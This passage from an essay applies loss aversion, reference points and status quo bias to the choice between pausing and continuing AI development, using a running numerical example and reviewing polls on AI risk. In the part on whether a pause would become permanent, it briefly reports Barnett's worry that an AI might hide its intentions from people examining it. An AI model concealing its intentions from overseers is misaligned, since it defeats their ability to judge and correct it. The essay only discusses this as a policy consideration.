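In version one of the running example, continuing beats a sure pause by 84 to 80 when *p*, the chance of catastrophe, is 0.16. Now suppose that a person counts losses double and has a reference point of 80. A pause is neither a gain nor a loss, so it scores 0. Continuing ends at either 100 or 0, which is a gain of 20 or a loss of 80:

0.84 × 20 − 2 × 0.16 × 80 = 16.8 − 25.6 = −8.8

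Loss aversion has overturned the ranking, and the person pauses.

If the person takes the benefits of advanced AI for granted, the reference point is 100, and a pause is a sure loss of 20, which scores −40. Continuing loses nothing if it goes well and 100 if it ends in catastrophe, so it scores −2 × 0.16 × 100 = −32, and the person chooses it over a pause.

From a reference point of 100, no outcome is a gain. Doubling the losses doubles both scores and can't change which is higher, since −16 beats −20 just as −32 beats −40. Loss aversion therefore gives this person no extra reason to continue. It has only stopped being a reason to pause. (Researchers who want to measure *λ* face the same problem, and have to use bets that include both gains and losses.)

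Other reference points are possible too:

| Reference point | Score for continuing | Score for pausing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +84 | +80 | Continue |
| 60 | +14.4 | +20 | Pause |
| 80 | −8.8 | 0 | Pause |
| 84 | −13.4 | −8 | Pause |
| 100 | −32 | −40 | Continue |

If losses count double, pausing is better for any reference point between 25 and about 90. A person can therefore prefer the paused world without seeing it as exactly normal, as long as a catastrophe would fall far below their reference point and safe advanced AI would clearly exceed it.

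From a reference point of 80, loss aversion also makes people much less tolerant of danger. Someone who counts losses double would continue only if *p* were below 0.11, instead of 0.20. At *p* = 0.16, people prefer the pause if their *λ* is above about 1.31. The average in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis is well above that threshold, but the average that Walasek and colleagues found is almost exactly at it, and loss-tolerant people are below it.

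The result also depends on the pause being safe. In version two, the pause ends at 92 or, with a midpoint chance of 0.2, at 32. From a reference point of 80, the pause can now bring a loss too, and it scores 0.8 × 12 − 2 × 0.2 × 48 = −9.6. Continuing still scores −8.8, which is now slightly better. The two options tie when *λ* is 2.25, which is also Tversky and Kahneman's estimate.

### Gambling to avoid a sure loss

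With a reference point of 100, only diminishing sensitivity can make people more willing to continue. A catastrophe is a loss five times as large as the cost of the pause, but with an exponent of 0.88 it feels only about four times as bad. If people used probabilities correctly, someone with this exponent would continue as long as *p* was below 0.24, instead of 0.20.

The effect could be larger. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found diminishing sensitivity for both gains and losses. Its average for losses corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71, which would raise the limit on *p* to about 0.32.

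But people also give small probabilities too much weight, which makes an unlikely catastrophe more frightening. Tversky and Kahneman's students show how the two tendencies combine:

| Chance of losing $100 | Expected loss | Sure loss that the median student thought equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $8 |
| 25% | $25 | $23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $42 |

The typical student would rather gamble than accept a sure loss of $50 when the chance of losing is 50 per cent, but would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the gamble when the chance is 5 per cent. At 16 per cent, these two tendencies nearly cancel out. Tversky and Kahneman's full formula gives a 16 per cent chance the weight of about 23 per cent. The person still continues, but the limit on *p* falls to about 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 that expected value alone gives.

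Diminishing sensitivity matters more when the pause is a large loss. If a pause were worth only 50, expected value alone would favour continuing until *p* reached 0.50, but under the full formula the person would continue until *p* reached about 0.64. A government that saw a pause as certain to be a national disaster, perhaps because a rival would take the lead, might therefore accept a very high risk to avoid pausing.

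It is less clear whether such patterns would survive careful deliberation. Imai and his co-authors found that estimates vary with the method of measurement. They also cite experiments in which the economist Ryan Oprea reproduced people's insensitivity to probabilities in tasks that were just as complicated but involved no risk. If the pattern comes mostly from the difficulty of the arithmetic, officials with the time and tools to do the calculations might show less of it.

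### What sets the reference point

Experiments on loss aversion seldom test where the reference point lies. About three-quarters of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' working paper are based on an assumed reference point of zero, meaning no change in the participant's money. Another 11.5 per cent use the status quo, and only 3.4 per cent use expectations. The choice makes little difference for a coin toss in a laboratory, because people who arrive with no particular hopes expect to leave with what they brought. But with AI, present circumstances and expectations can differ greatly.

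Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, assume that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. They also require the expectation to be rational, so a person can't expect to do something they would refuse to do when the time came. They call an expectation that meets this requirement a personal equilibrium.

In their theory, people care about both an outcome's ordinary value and how it compares with what they expected. If they were unsure what to expect, they compare it with each outcome they thought possible, weighted by its probability. The table applies the theory to version one, counting losses double and giving the two kinds of value equal weight.

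| What the person expected | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 84 − 8.8 = 75.2 | 80 | Pause |
| Continued development | 84 − 13.4 = 70.6 | 80 − 20.8 = 59.2 | Continue |

Someone who expected a pause will want one, while someone who expected continued development will want to continue, mainly because a pause would take away benefits they had thought 84 per cent likely. Both expectations are personal equilibria, so two people with the same values and the same estimate of *p* can disagree simply because they expected different policies.

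When there are several personal equilibria, Kőszegi and Rabin assume people choose the plan that is worth most in advance. That would be the pause, which is worth 80 compared with 70.6 for continuing, because a person who plans on a sure outcome can't be disappointed. But this assumes people form their plans from scratch. After years of rapid progress, most people probably already have an expectation about AI, and it's unlikely to be a pause.

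The timing of a pause could affect how much people oppose it. A sudden halt would feel like a loss to anyone who expected faster progress, while one announced years ahead would give people time to adjust their expectations. The theory doesn't specify how long that takes, only that the relevant expectations are recent.

Higgins and Liberman (2018) argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* that people can use standards other than the status quo as reference points, and can use several at once. Someone who gave equal weight to the reference points of 80 and 100 would prefer the pause by only 0.4 points, because the two comparisons nearly cancel out. Higgins and Liberman add that the status quo isn't necessarily neutral. For a person in constant pain, staying the same may feel like a loss.

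### A patient, a worker and an investor

The theory suggests that people with different interests in AI, such as patients, workers and investors, might have different reference points, but this is an inference rather than a finding about those groups.

Suppose two patients have the same incurable illness. One has no hope of a cure, while the other expects AI to produce one within three years. A pause that delays the cure by two years leaves both as ill as they are today. Neither has lost anything if the reference point is present health, but the second has lost two years of good health if the reference point is what each patient expected. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) presents a model in which people react to news about the future as soon as they hear it, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases. Under this model, the second patient would feel the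 loss when the government announced the pause.

That patient may oppose the pause because two years matter more to someone who is seriously ill, rather than because of loss aversion. A catastrophe would also be a loss to them, and it would also count double.

A worker who fears replacement might earn $50,000 a year now and $30,000 if continued development leads to AI replacing them. Suppose their reference point is the pay they expect. While they expect to keep the job, a pause that saves it prevents a loss of $20,000, which counts as $40,000 if losses count double. Once they expect to be replaced, the same pause brings an unexpected gain of $20,000, which counts as just $20,000. Loss aversion would then make workers want a pause most when they first feel threatened, and less after they have accepted that their jobs will go. If the reference point is present pay instead, their support would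 stay strong for as long as they have the job.

Kőszegi and Rabin apply the same idea to a single working day. In their model, workers are more likely to stop early if they have already earned more than they expected, but more likely to turn up and keep working if they expected to earn a lot. The same earnings can therefore lead a worker to stop or to continue, depending on whether the worker expected them.

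An investor's case is different because share prices already include expected growth, so the investor already owns part of the value of future progress. Suppose shares in an AI company cost $100, and $30 of that reflects growth that has yet to happen. If a pause removes the prospect of that growth, the price falls to $70. The investor has lost $30 relative to both what they held before the pause and what they expected, even though the company may be earning the same amount as the day before. But a person who bought the shares at $50 might compare the new price with what they paid, in which case the pause reduces their gain from $50 to $20.

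## Whether progress or a halt counts as the status quo

An investor whose shares are already priced for future growth and a worker who wants to keep the same job could both say they want things to stay as they are. The investor would oppose a pause in AI development, while the worker might support one. Status quo bias could influence either of them, but nobody can predict its direction without knowing what each person considers the status quo.

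### Four meanings of "status quo"

The status quo can mean the present state of the world, including which AI systems exist, who has which job and which countries are strongest. A halt preserves this better than continued development does, though not perfectly, because existing systems would continue to spread. In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asks companies to stop building more powerful AI and to work on spreading the models they already have, whose benefits he thinks are only beginning to arrive. Under such a halt, offices and hospitals might still change a great deal for years.

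The status quo can also mean the present rate of change. People have got used to better models every few months, and a halt would end that. Much of the public debate is worded as if this were the only meaning. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and conducted 57 interviews with people who work in the field. One of the three main debates they describe is whether to slow down or speed up AI development, which treats today's speed as the starting point. It would be useful to know whether people answer differently when asked how far AI should go rather than how fast.

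In law and business, the status quo is usually the default, or what happens if nobody makes a new decision. For AI, that is currently continued development, since an American company needs no permit to train a larger model.

The status quo can also be what people expect. Most people probably expect AI development to continue because it always has. But expectations can change much faster than laws or technology. If the United States and China announced a credible treaty, people might expect a halt long before anyone stopped a training run.

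A halt is therefore the status quo if the term means the present state of the world, while continuing is the status quo if it means the rate of change, the default or, probably, what people expect. Nobody knows how strongly each meaning influences people, so counting the meanings doesn't settle which option the bias favours. We can't learn this from the classic experiments. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question, the existing investment was what the heir owned, would keep by doing nothing and presumably expected to own. Unlike AI, it also wasn't growing more powerful every few months. People favoured it, but the experiment can't show which of these features attracted them.

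People can disagree even about what is currently happening. In August 2026 the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought that frontier AI was "sort of paused". *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the companies to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down and may not overtake. There was no formal agreement, but the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before their wide release. Yet Amodei says that AI progress began to accelerate sharply around that summer. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Siegler was looking at the industry from outside and Amodei runs one of the companies. A pause might therefore seem like a continuation of the status quo to a reader of Siegler's column and an abrupt change to an engineer at Anthropic.

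### Acceleration, pacing and a moratorium already in force

If progress speeds up by itself, continuing development does not preserve the present rate of change. Suppose AI capability stands at 100 on some index and rose by 10 points last year. If companies continue, AI systems help build their successors, and each year's gain is 50% larger than the last.

| Policy | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Level after three years |
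|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pacing at last year's speed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| Continuing | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 | about 171 |

Only pacing keeps AI progress at last year's speed. After three years, continuing is 41 points from that steady path and a halt is 30 points from it, so a person attached to the present rate of change should dislike continuing more than a halt. If recursive self-improvement works as Amodei believes, his case for pacing is partly a case for preserving the current rate of change.

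A supporter of continued development could reply that the index is misleading. If capability doubles every year, the yearly gain in points keeps rising while the doubling time stays the same, so whether progress is accelerating depends on which of the two one measures. I doubt many people have a settled view on whether they are used to a certain number of points a year or a certain number of doublings.

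Acceleration also means that doing nothing no longer keeps things the same. Continuing is still the default, but it now leads to a world that differs more from today's than any alternative would. People who mainly dislike change and people who mainly dislike intervening would have agreed about most past policies, but they should disagree about whether to pause AI development.

The default can also differ between developing a model and selling it. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. These measures restricted sales but not development. If vetting before release became law, a company could by default train a new model but not sell it. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes is different because the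 company gets permission automatically when the period ends.

The last hard case is a moratorium that has already been in force for some years.

| Meaning of "status quo" | Steady progress | Progress that speeds up by itself | Moratorium in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state of the world | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Present rate of change | Continuing | Pacing | Halt |
| What happens if nobody acts | Continuing | Continuing | Halt, unless it has an end date |
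| What people expect | Probably continuing | Depends on whether they foresee the acceleration | Depends on when they think it will end |

In the last column, an open-ended moratorium counts as the status quo under the first three meanings, and also under the fourth if people expect it to last. Today, which option counts as the status quo depends on the meaning used. Status quo bias should therefore make an established halt harder to leave than continued development is now, even if the arguments on each side are equally good.

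### Technology that people grew up with

The novelist Douglas Adams joked that people accept whatever exists when they are born and think that anything invented after they turn 35 is against the natural order. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies that tested a more careful version of this idea with 2,454 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

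The first study was an experiment on aerogel, an extremely light material made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. So few people have heard of aerogel that the researchers could invent a date for it. They told some participants that it dated from 15 years before their own birth and others that it dated from 15 years after. Everyone also read that aerogel was now in wide use, and then rated its effect on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Participants told that aerogel predated their birth rated it more favourably. Only the date differed, so the material's merits can't explain the result.

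The difference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the true effect may be smaller. *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (Wu, 2025) repeated the experiment with 396 people from a sample designed to resemble the American population. The average rating was 1.15 among those who thought aerogel predated them and 1.04 among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. However, the replication had only about a 70 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and its margin of error includes that effect. Together, the two results suggest an effect of perhaps a sixth of a standard deviation. Both groups in the replication thought on average that aerogel was good for society, including the group that thought it was newer.

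The other three studies used real technologies with their real dates. Fisher told Nautilus that the follow-up work covered more than 60 of them. Participants' age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their attitude to it, and the older they were when it appeared, the more sceptical they were. These studies are less conclusive about the cause, because the researchers could not assign participants' ages. Fisher accepts that with a single technology, such as the smartphone, older people might be better placed to see what is wrong with it. He thinks the status quo explanation becomes convincing only when the pattern holds across many technologies.

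Smiley and Fisher also measured how much each person tended to rely on the status quo when making decisions. The relationship between age and attitude varied with this tendency, which is some evidence that attachment to the status quo is involved, and not just a general gloominess that comes with age.

Protzko and Schooler, in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, studied the same question by asking 1,500 American adults which of 24 technologies and social changes were corrupting the young, and which they had experienced as children. Participants blamed social media most often, at 73 per cent, while only 2 per cent blamed novels, which had worried moralists in the eighteenth century. People were more suspicious of things they had not grown up with. For example, 17 per cent of those who had grown up without heavy metal thought it corrupting, compared with 10 per cent of those who had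 grown up with it.

The comparison was within each person, so the effect isn't just due to some people complaining about everything. But it shrank by more than half once the analysis allowed for differences between the items. Much of the raw effect therefore arose because almost everyone, whatever their childhood, suspects social media more than calculators, perhaps rightly.

The simplest application to AI is that people will object less as they get used to it. Timing is one of several difficulties with using that to predict views on a pause. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no one born after its release will vote in an American election until about 2040. If the pattern holds, every voter until then should be at least a little wary of chatbots, and governments will probably have made the important decisions about AI by that time.

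It is also unclear what people are getting used to. A teenager who does homework with a chatbot may come to see it as ordinary, but a pause wouldn't take that chatbot away, because the dispute is about models that nobody has used yet. Familiarity with today's AI would favour continued development if people see the next model as more of the same, and might favour a halt if they see it as a threat to the technology they already like. I know of no experiment that distinguishes these two effects. Children born during a long halt would grow up with chatbots and nothing more capable, so they would have reason to see any later model as strange.

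### Warming to what seems likely

Expectations might influence what people prefer as well as what they consider normal. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave people different forecasts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate's presidency more desirable when his stated chances were higher, even if he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party showed no such change. In a second study, students found a large change in their tuition fees more desirable when they were told it was more likely, but the forecast had no such effect when the change was small.

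People come to accept an outcome before it happens, provided they care about it and can't do much to prevent it. Psychologists call this anticipatory rationalisation.

Critics of the AI industry often complain that talk of inevitability helps it, and these results give the complaint some support. If people hear repeatedly that nobody can stop AI, those who care most about it may start to see advantages in it. The same effect applies to any outcome people expect, so a pause would also become more appealing if it began to look likely.

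A pause that looked only possible might not benefit from status quo bias. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found that people tended to accept a restriction on their freedom when it was certain to take effect, but to resent it when there was a chance it wouldn't. If the same holds for AI, supporters of a pause would face the most resentment during the long period when governments are discussing it.

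Talk of inevitability can also reduce support for a pause without changing what anyone wants. In version two of the running example, a person who becomes convinced that the pause must fail should stop supporting it. Pollsters who ask only whether people support a pause can't distinguish this person from one who has learned to like the alternative. They would need to ask how good or bad each outcome would be, as Kay and his colleagues did.

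The claim that AI is inevitable is an argument against a pause only if it means that AI must come at today's speed. That is harder to defend than the claim that AI will come eventually. Someone could be certain that people will eventually build superintelligence and still think that 2060 would be a much better date than 2028.

### Whether a temporary pause would become permanent

Once a pause begins, people's tendency to accept the existing state of affairs favors it. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin compared people's attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably in the days after it began, and something similar happened with a smoking ban in Ontario. If an AI pause had the same effect, it would be more popular a week after it started than a week before.

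The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause could easily last longer than its supporters intend. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will impose legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A government might ban advanced AI outright or regulate it so strictly that the effect is the same. He compared the effect of such regulation to nuclear power in the United States, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

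The remaining route is a temporary pause that governments keep extending. Barnett's example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its reactors. He thinks the same could happen with AI because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. The main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. If a pause ends only when companies supply such proof, it may last for decades. Meanwhile the compute overhang would grow, giving officials more reason to delay restarting. People who wanted a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could also push to extend the pause.

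The German case is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to giving up nuclear power, and the government had extended the life of its reactors only in late 2010, a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium suspended that extension, and in the summer of 2011 parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. The pause continued because politicians made a new decision, which returned the country to a plan older than the pause. The example does show that a short pause can give opponents of a technology an opportunity.

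Other moratoriums ended fairly quickly. Biologists who stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the next year. The US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted that pause in 2017, when it had a review process. Barnett acknowledges both cases. He offers nuclear testing as a counterexample, since a moratorium in 1958 preceded the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. But the Soviet Union broke that moratorium in 1961 and the United States followed, so governments had to negotiate a ban afresh.

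If AI development were paused, many capable people would be impatient to resume it, as they were with recombinant DNA research. Unlike AI researchers, though, biologists could agree on what a safe laboratory looked like. Barnett himself doubts that anyone could maintain a long pause without something like a global police state, because training advanced AI keeps getting cheaper. This is a serious objection to a permanent pause, but also a reason to expect that a pause would end.

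In November 2026, wolajacy argued that AI progress depends on huge investment, which in turn depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave, probably causing an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest dry up. Only the slow improvement of computer chips would then drive progress. This argument would apply even if the law expired on schedule.

wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as evidence that markets are easily frightened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, mentions that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him. The episode does show that investors can panic, but it also shows how quickly a government will act to rescue the industry, which is evidence that a stalled industry would still have political support. Under most proposals, companies could also keep selling their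 existing models during a pause, so they would still have customers, staff and data centres when it ended.

Barnett expects that a restart could bring a sudden leap, whereas wolajacy expects hardly any progress. If investors did leave, companies would buy fewer chips and the leap would be smaller, so the two dangers partly cancel out.

Three weeks before wolajacy's post, Grace had argued that there is little risk of a pause lasting an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She also suspects that these supporters trust today's society to make the decision much more than they trust a future one, and that they would give up a great deal to have today's society make it.

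Her argument is strongest against a permanent pause. It does less to rule out a fifteen-year pause, which would matter a great deal to anyone who is old or ill now. People can also fail to agree on how to restart something even when they remember that it would be valuable.

How much this risk should count depends on how bad a permanent halt would be. In version one of the running example, the pause is worth 80, and continuing is worth 70 if the chance of catastrophe is 0.30. Now suppose the pause might become permanent.

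| Value of a permanent halt | Chance of permanence above which continuing is better |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 12.5% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 70 or more | None |

wolajacy thinks that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, so the first row probably fits that view, and even a modest risk that a pause becomes permanent would settle the choice. The last row fits someone who is fairly content with the world of 2026, and that person can ignore the risk. Barnett's range of 10 to 50 per cent is the chance that long restrictions arise in any way, so it can't be compared directly with the right-hand column, which covers only the chance that a temporary pause turns into a long one.

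Few supporters of a pause want a permanent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, yet he says in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Nate Soares, that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He denies that the choice is between getting the benefits of AI now and never getting them. Barnett would answer that the people who start a pause may not be the ones who decide when it ends.

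Policymakers who set the terms of a pause could decide how it ends. A pause with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts, so anyone who wants to prolong it has to win a fresh argument, as the opponents of nuclear power did in Germany. If the pause is open-ended, whoever wants to restart development has to make the case instead. Omission bias also favors waiting, because an official who approved a new model would be responsible for anything it did, while few people would blame an official who waited.

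The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting progress) from "green-lighting" (approving further steps once they are safe enough) in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries, because inspectors might need to see algorithms that each side wants to keep secret. Governments could agree on a halt first and leave the approval process for later. That would be quicker, but they would have no agreed way to end the pause until they had worked out the process.

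Lifland favours resuming development only if talks with China fail, so the pause could end without proof that AI is safe. This avoids Barnett's problem of a test that no company can pass, but restarting then would be awkward, because the government would have to tell the public that AI was still as dangerous as when the pause began.

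## What surveys and experiments show about AI

Much of the evidence about defaults and familiarity comes from decisions unrelated to AI. Researchers have also asked the public about AI directly, but seldom in a way that separates a preference for the default or the familiar from a belief that AI is dangerous.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each person saw nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

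People chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. This average includes the roughly 43 per cent of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so people must have chosen safety about 61 per cent of the time when the purposes differed.

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (percentage points) |
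|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| Germany | 21 |
| United States | 17 |
| South Africa | 14 |
| Brazil | 9 |
| India | 3 |
| China | 1 |

The differences in India and China were not statistically significant.

People who chose safety over innovation may not want a pause. Someone who wants companies to keep building better models, but to test them more carefully, could choose the safety proposal every time. The experiment also can't show whether people favour the status quo, because participants had to pick one of two new proposals, with no option to leave things as they were.

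Presentation affects answers about AI. When people chose between two proposals, they picked the one on the left 56 per cent of the time and the one on the right 44 per cent, a gap about as large as the advantage a proposal gained from aiming at safety. The order was random, so this doesn't distort the main result. But if position matters this much, labelling one policy as the status quo could easily affect answers too.

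### Perceived unpredictability and ambiguity aversion

Before making their choices, people rated how predictable AI's consequences for society are. Those who thought them unpredictable more strongly preferred safety over innovation. This is only weak evidence of ambiguity aversion.

The main problem is that the question measures how uncertain AI seems to a person, while ambiguity aversion is how much they dislike that uncertainty. In the smooth model of Klibanoff and his co-authors, the weights *μ* represent the uncertainty and the function *φ* represents the person's attitude to it. Suppose someone with no ambiguity aversion thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.05. They then read about AI systems behaving strangely and decide the chance could be from 0.05 to 0.45, with 0.25 as their best estimate. On the running example's scale, the value of continuing falls from 95 to 75, so they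 now prefer a sure pause worth 80. AI now seems less predictable to them, but they have become more cautious only because they think a catastrophe is more likely.

"Unpredictable" is also a vague word. A roulette spin is unpredictable even though everyone knows the odds, so some people may have had ordinary risk in mind.

The researchers also did not assign these views at random. People who found AI unpredictable were somewhat more likely to see it as a risk (a correlation of 0.21). They also trusted governments and technology companies less, and the comparison did not adjust for these differences. A better test would be to tell some people that experts agree on the chance of a catastrophe and others that experts disagree, while keeping the average estimate the same.

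The people who found AI less predictable were slightly less likely to agree that AI needs regulation, which does not fit well with the idea that uncertainty by itself makes people want restraint. The correlation was only −0.07, too weak to support a firm conclusion, but it would make sense if people who distrust governments see regulation as another gamble with unknown odds.

### Polls on the speed of AI development

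*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Another 27 per cent thought the speed was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

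If people were attached to a familiar rate of progress, complaints about speed should have grown when AI sped up in the summer of 2026. There is no clear sign that they did. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 per cent said "too quickly", 19 per cent "about right", 2 per cent "too slowly" and 16 per cent "not sure". Excluding the unsure, 75 per cent said "too quickly", a higher share than in September. But the two polls came from different organisations and handled uncertain answers differently, so they can't show whether opinion changed.

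Most people object to the current speed of AI development, but these majorities don't show that status quo bias is weak. Suppose, as a rough guide, that Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula applies and that 64 per cent of people would choose slower development.

| What people see as the existing state | Support now | Support with no status quo | Support if they saw the other option as existing |
|---|---|---|---|
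| Continuing at today's speed | 64% | 77% | 81% |
| A world without much more capable AI | 64% | 57% | 47% |

The same poll result fits both rows. In the first, the bias reduces support for a slowdown, and in the second it creates part of the majority. Saying that AI is developing too fast is not quite the same as choosing a slower policy, so these figures only show how much could depend on the default.

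The polls also disagree about whether people want to slow AI development or pause it. CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that AI was safe. The institute campaigns for a pause, so the wording deserves a close look. The phrase "until safety is proven" gives people a reason to pause and suggests that the pause will end.

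Nearly three-quarters of the adults in the institute's survey also supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must therefore have supported both this and an immediate pause. They might want a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they might welcome anything that sounds careful. Counting each policy's supporters doesn't show which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

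*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that made voters choose between two approaches to AI development. Eight in ten wanted careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option included its own justification, so the result mixes views about speed with views about risk and China. The question also did not make clear which option was closer to what companies were already doing.

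Many of these opinions may be weakly held. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said that AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. People who haven't thought much about a policy might be more easily swayed by its label, though none of these polls tested that.

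### Belief that AI is dangerous

In 2023, when AI was far less capable, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked Americans about stronger measures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. Support for drastic restrictions therefore predates the political dispute of 2026. Also in 2023, 48 per cent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

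Anyone who really believes advanced AI is dangerous has an obvious reason to want a ban, even if their attitude to uncertainty and change is ordinary. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined this link using answers from 1,099 people. It measured perceived danger by averaging agreement with four statements, one about extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. It compared this average with support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI.

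Perceived danger was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived danger was associated with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans, after allowing for demographics and for trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. The analysis explained between 20 and 28 per cent of the variation without perceived danger, and 46 per cent with it.

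This is what one would expect if people want to slow AI mainly because they think it is dangerous, but the survey doesn't prove it, because it shows only that the two views go together. Someone who already dislikes AI companies might agree with any negative statement about AI. Respondents were also asked only whether they agreed that AI "may be harmful", which a person could accept whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Someone who thinks harm is unlikely but hates not knowing the odds might agree strongly. The measure of belief could therefore include some ambiguity aversion, which the analysis cannot remove.

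Other AIMS results loosely fit an attachment to the familiar. Older people were slightly more in favour of slowing AI, which is consistent with Smiley and Fisher's studies of technologies that appeared later in people's lives. People who encountered AI more often were less in favour of slowing it, though they may have grown used to AI or sought it out because they already liked it.

Political differences are also hard to attribute to a stable dislike of change. In the 2023 data, conservatives were more likely to support bans and no less likely to support slowing AI. By September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats but only 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions were different, and conservatives and Republicans aren't the same group. Still, the partisan gap probably has more to do with President Trump's opposition to a slowdown than with how each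 party's voters feel about uncertainty.

AIMS also shows a small wording effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" was 4.90. Average agreement with the opposite statement, which began "I oppose", was 3.40, but perfectly consistent answers would have averaged 3.10. Some respondents probably tend to agree with any statement in a survey. This is a different problem from loss aversion, since neither statement described the results of regulation as gains or losses.

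### Forecasts of earlier AI

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment in March 2024 to test whether people's views change when they think powerful AI is close. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with one group for each year. The fourth group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises the results.

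The forecasts had almost no effect on support for government policies, including limits on automation, retraining for workers and a universal basic income. The results for worry are less clear. According to UC Merced's summary, people who read shorter timelines were slightly more anxious about their jobs, but the summary later reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

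A forecast of imminent AI should increase support for limits by making the danger more urgent. But if people judge gains and losses against what they expect, as Kőszegi and Rabin assume, it should also make a world with powerful AI seem more normal and limits more like a loss. The two effects may have cancelled out, but more likely the forecasts didn't shift expectations enough to test either one, since people's predictions of when jobs would disappear hardly changed.

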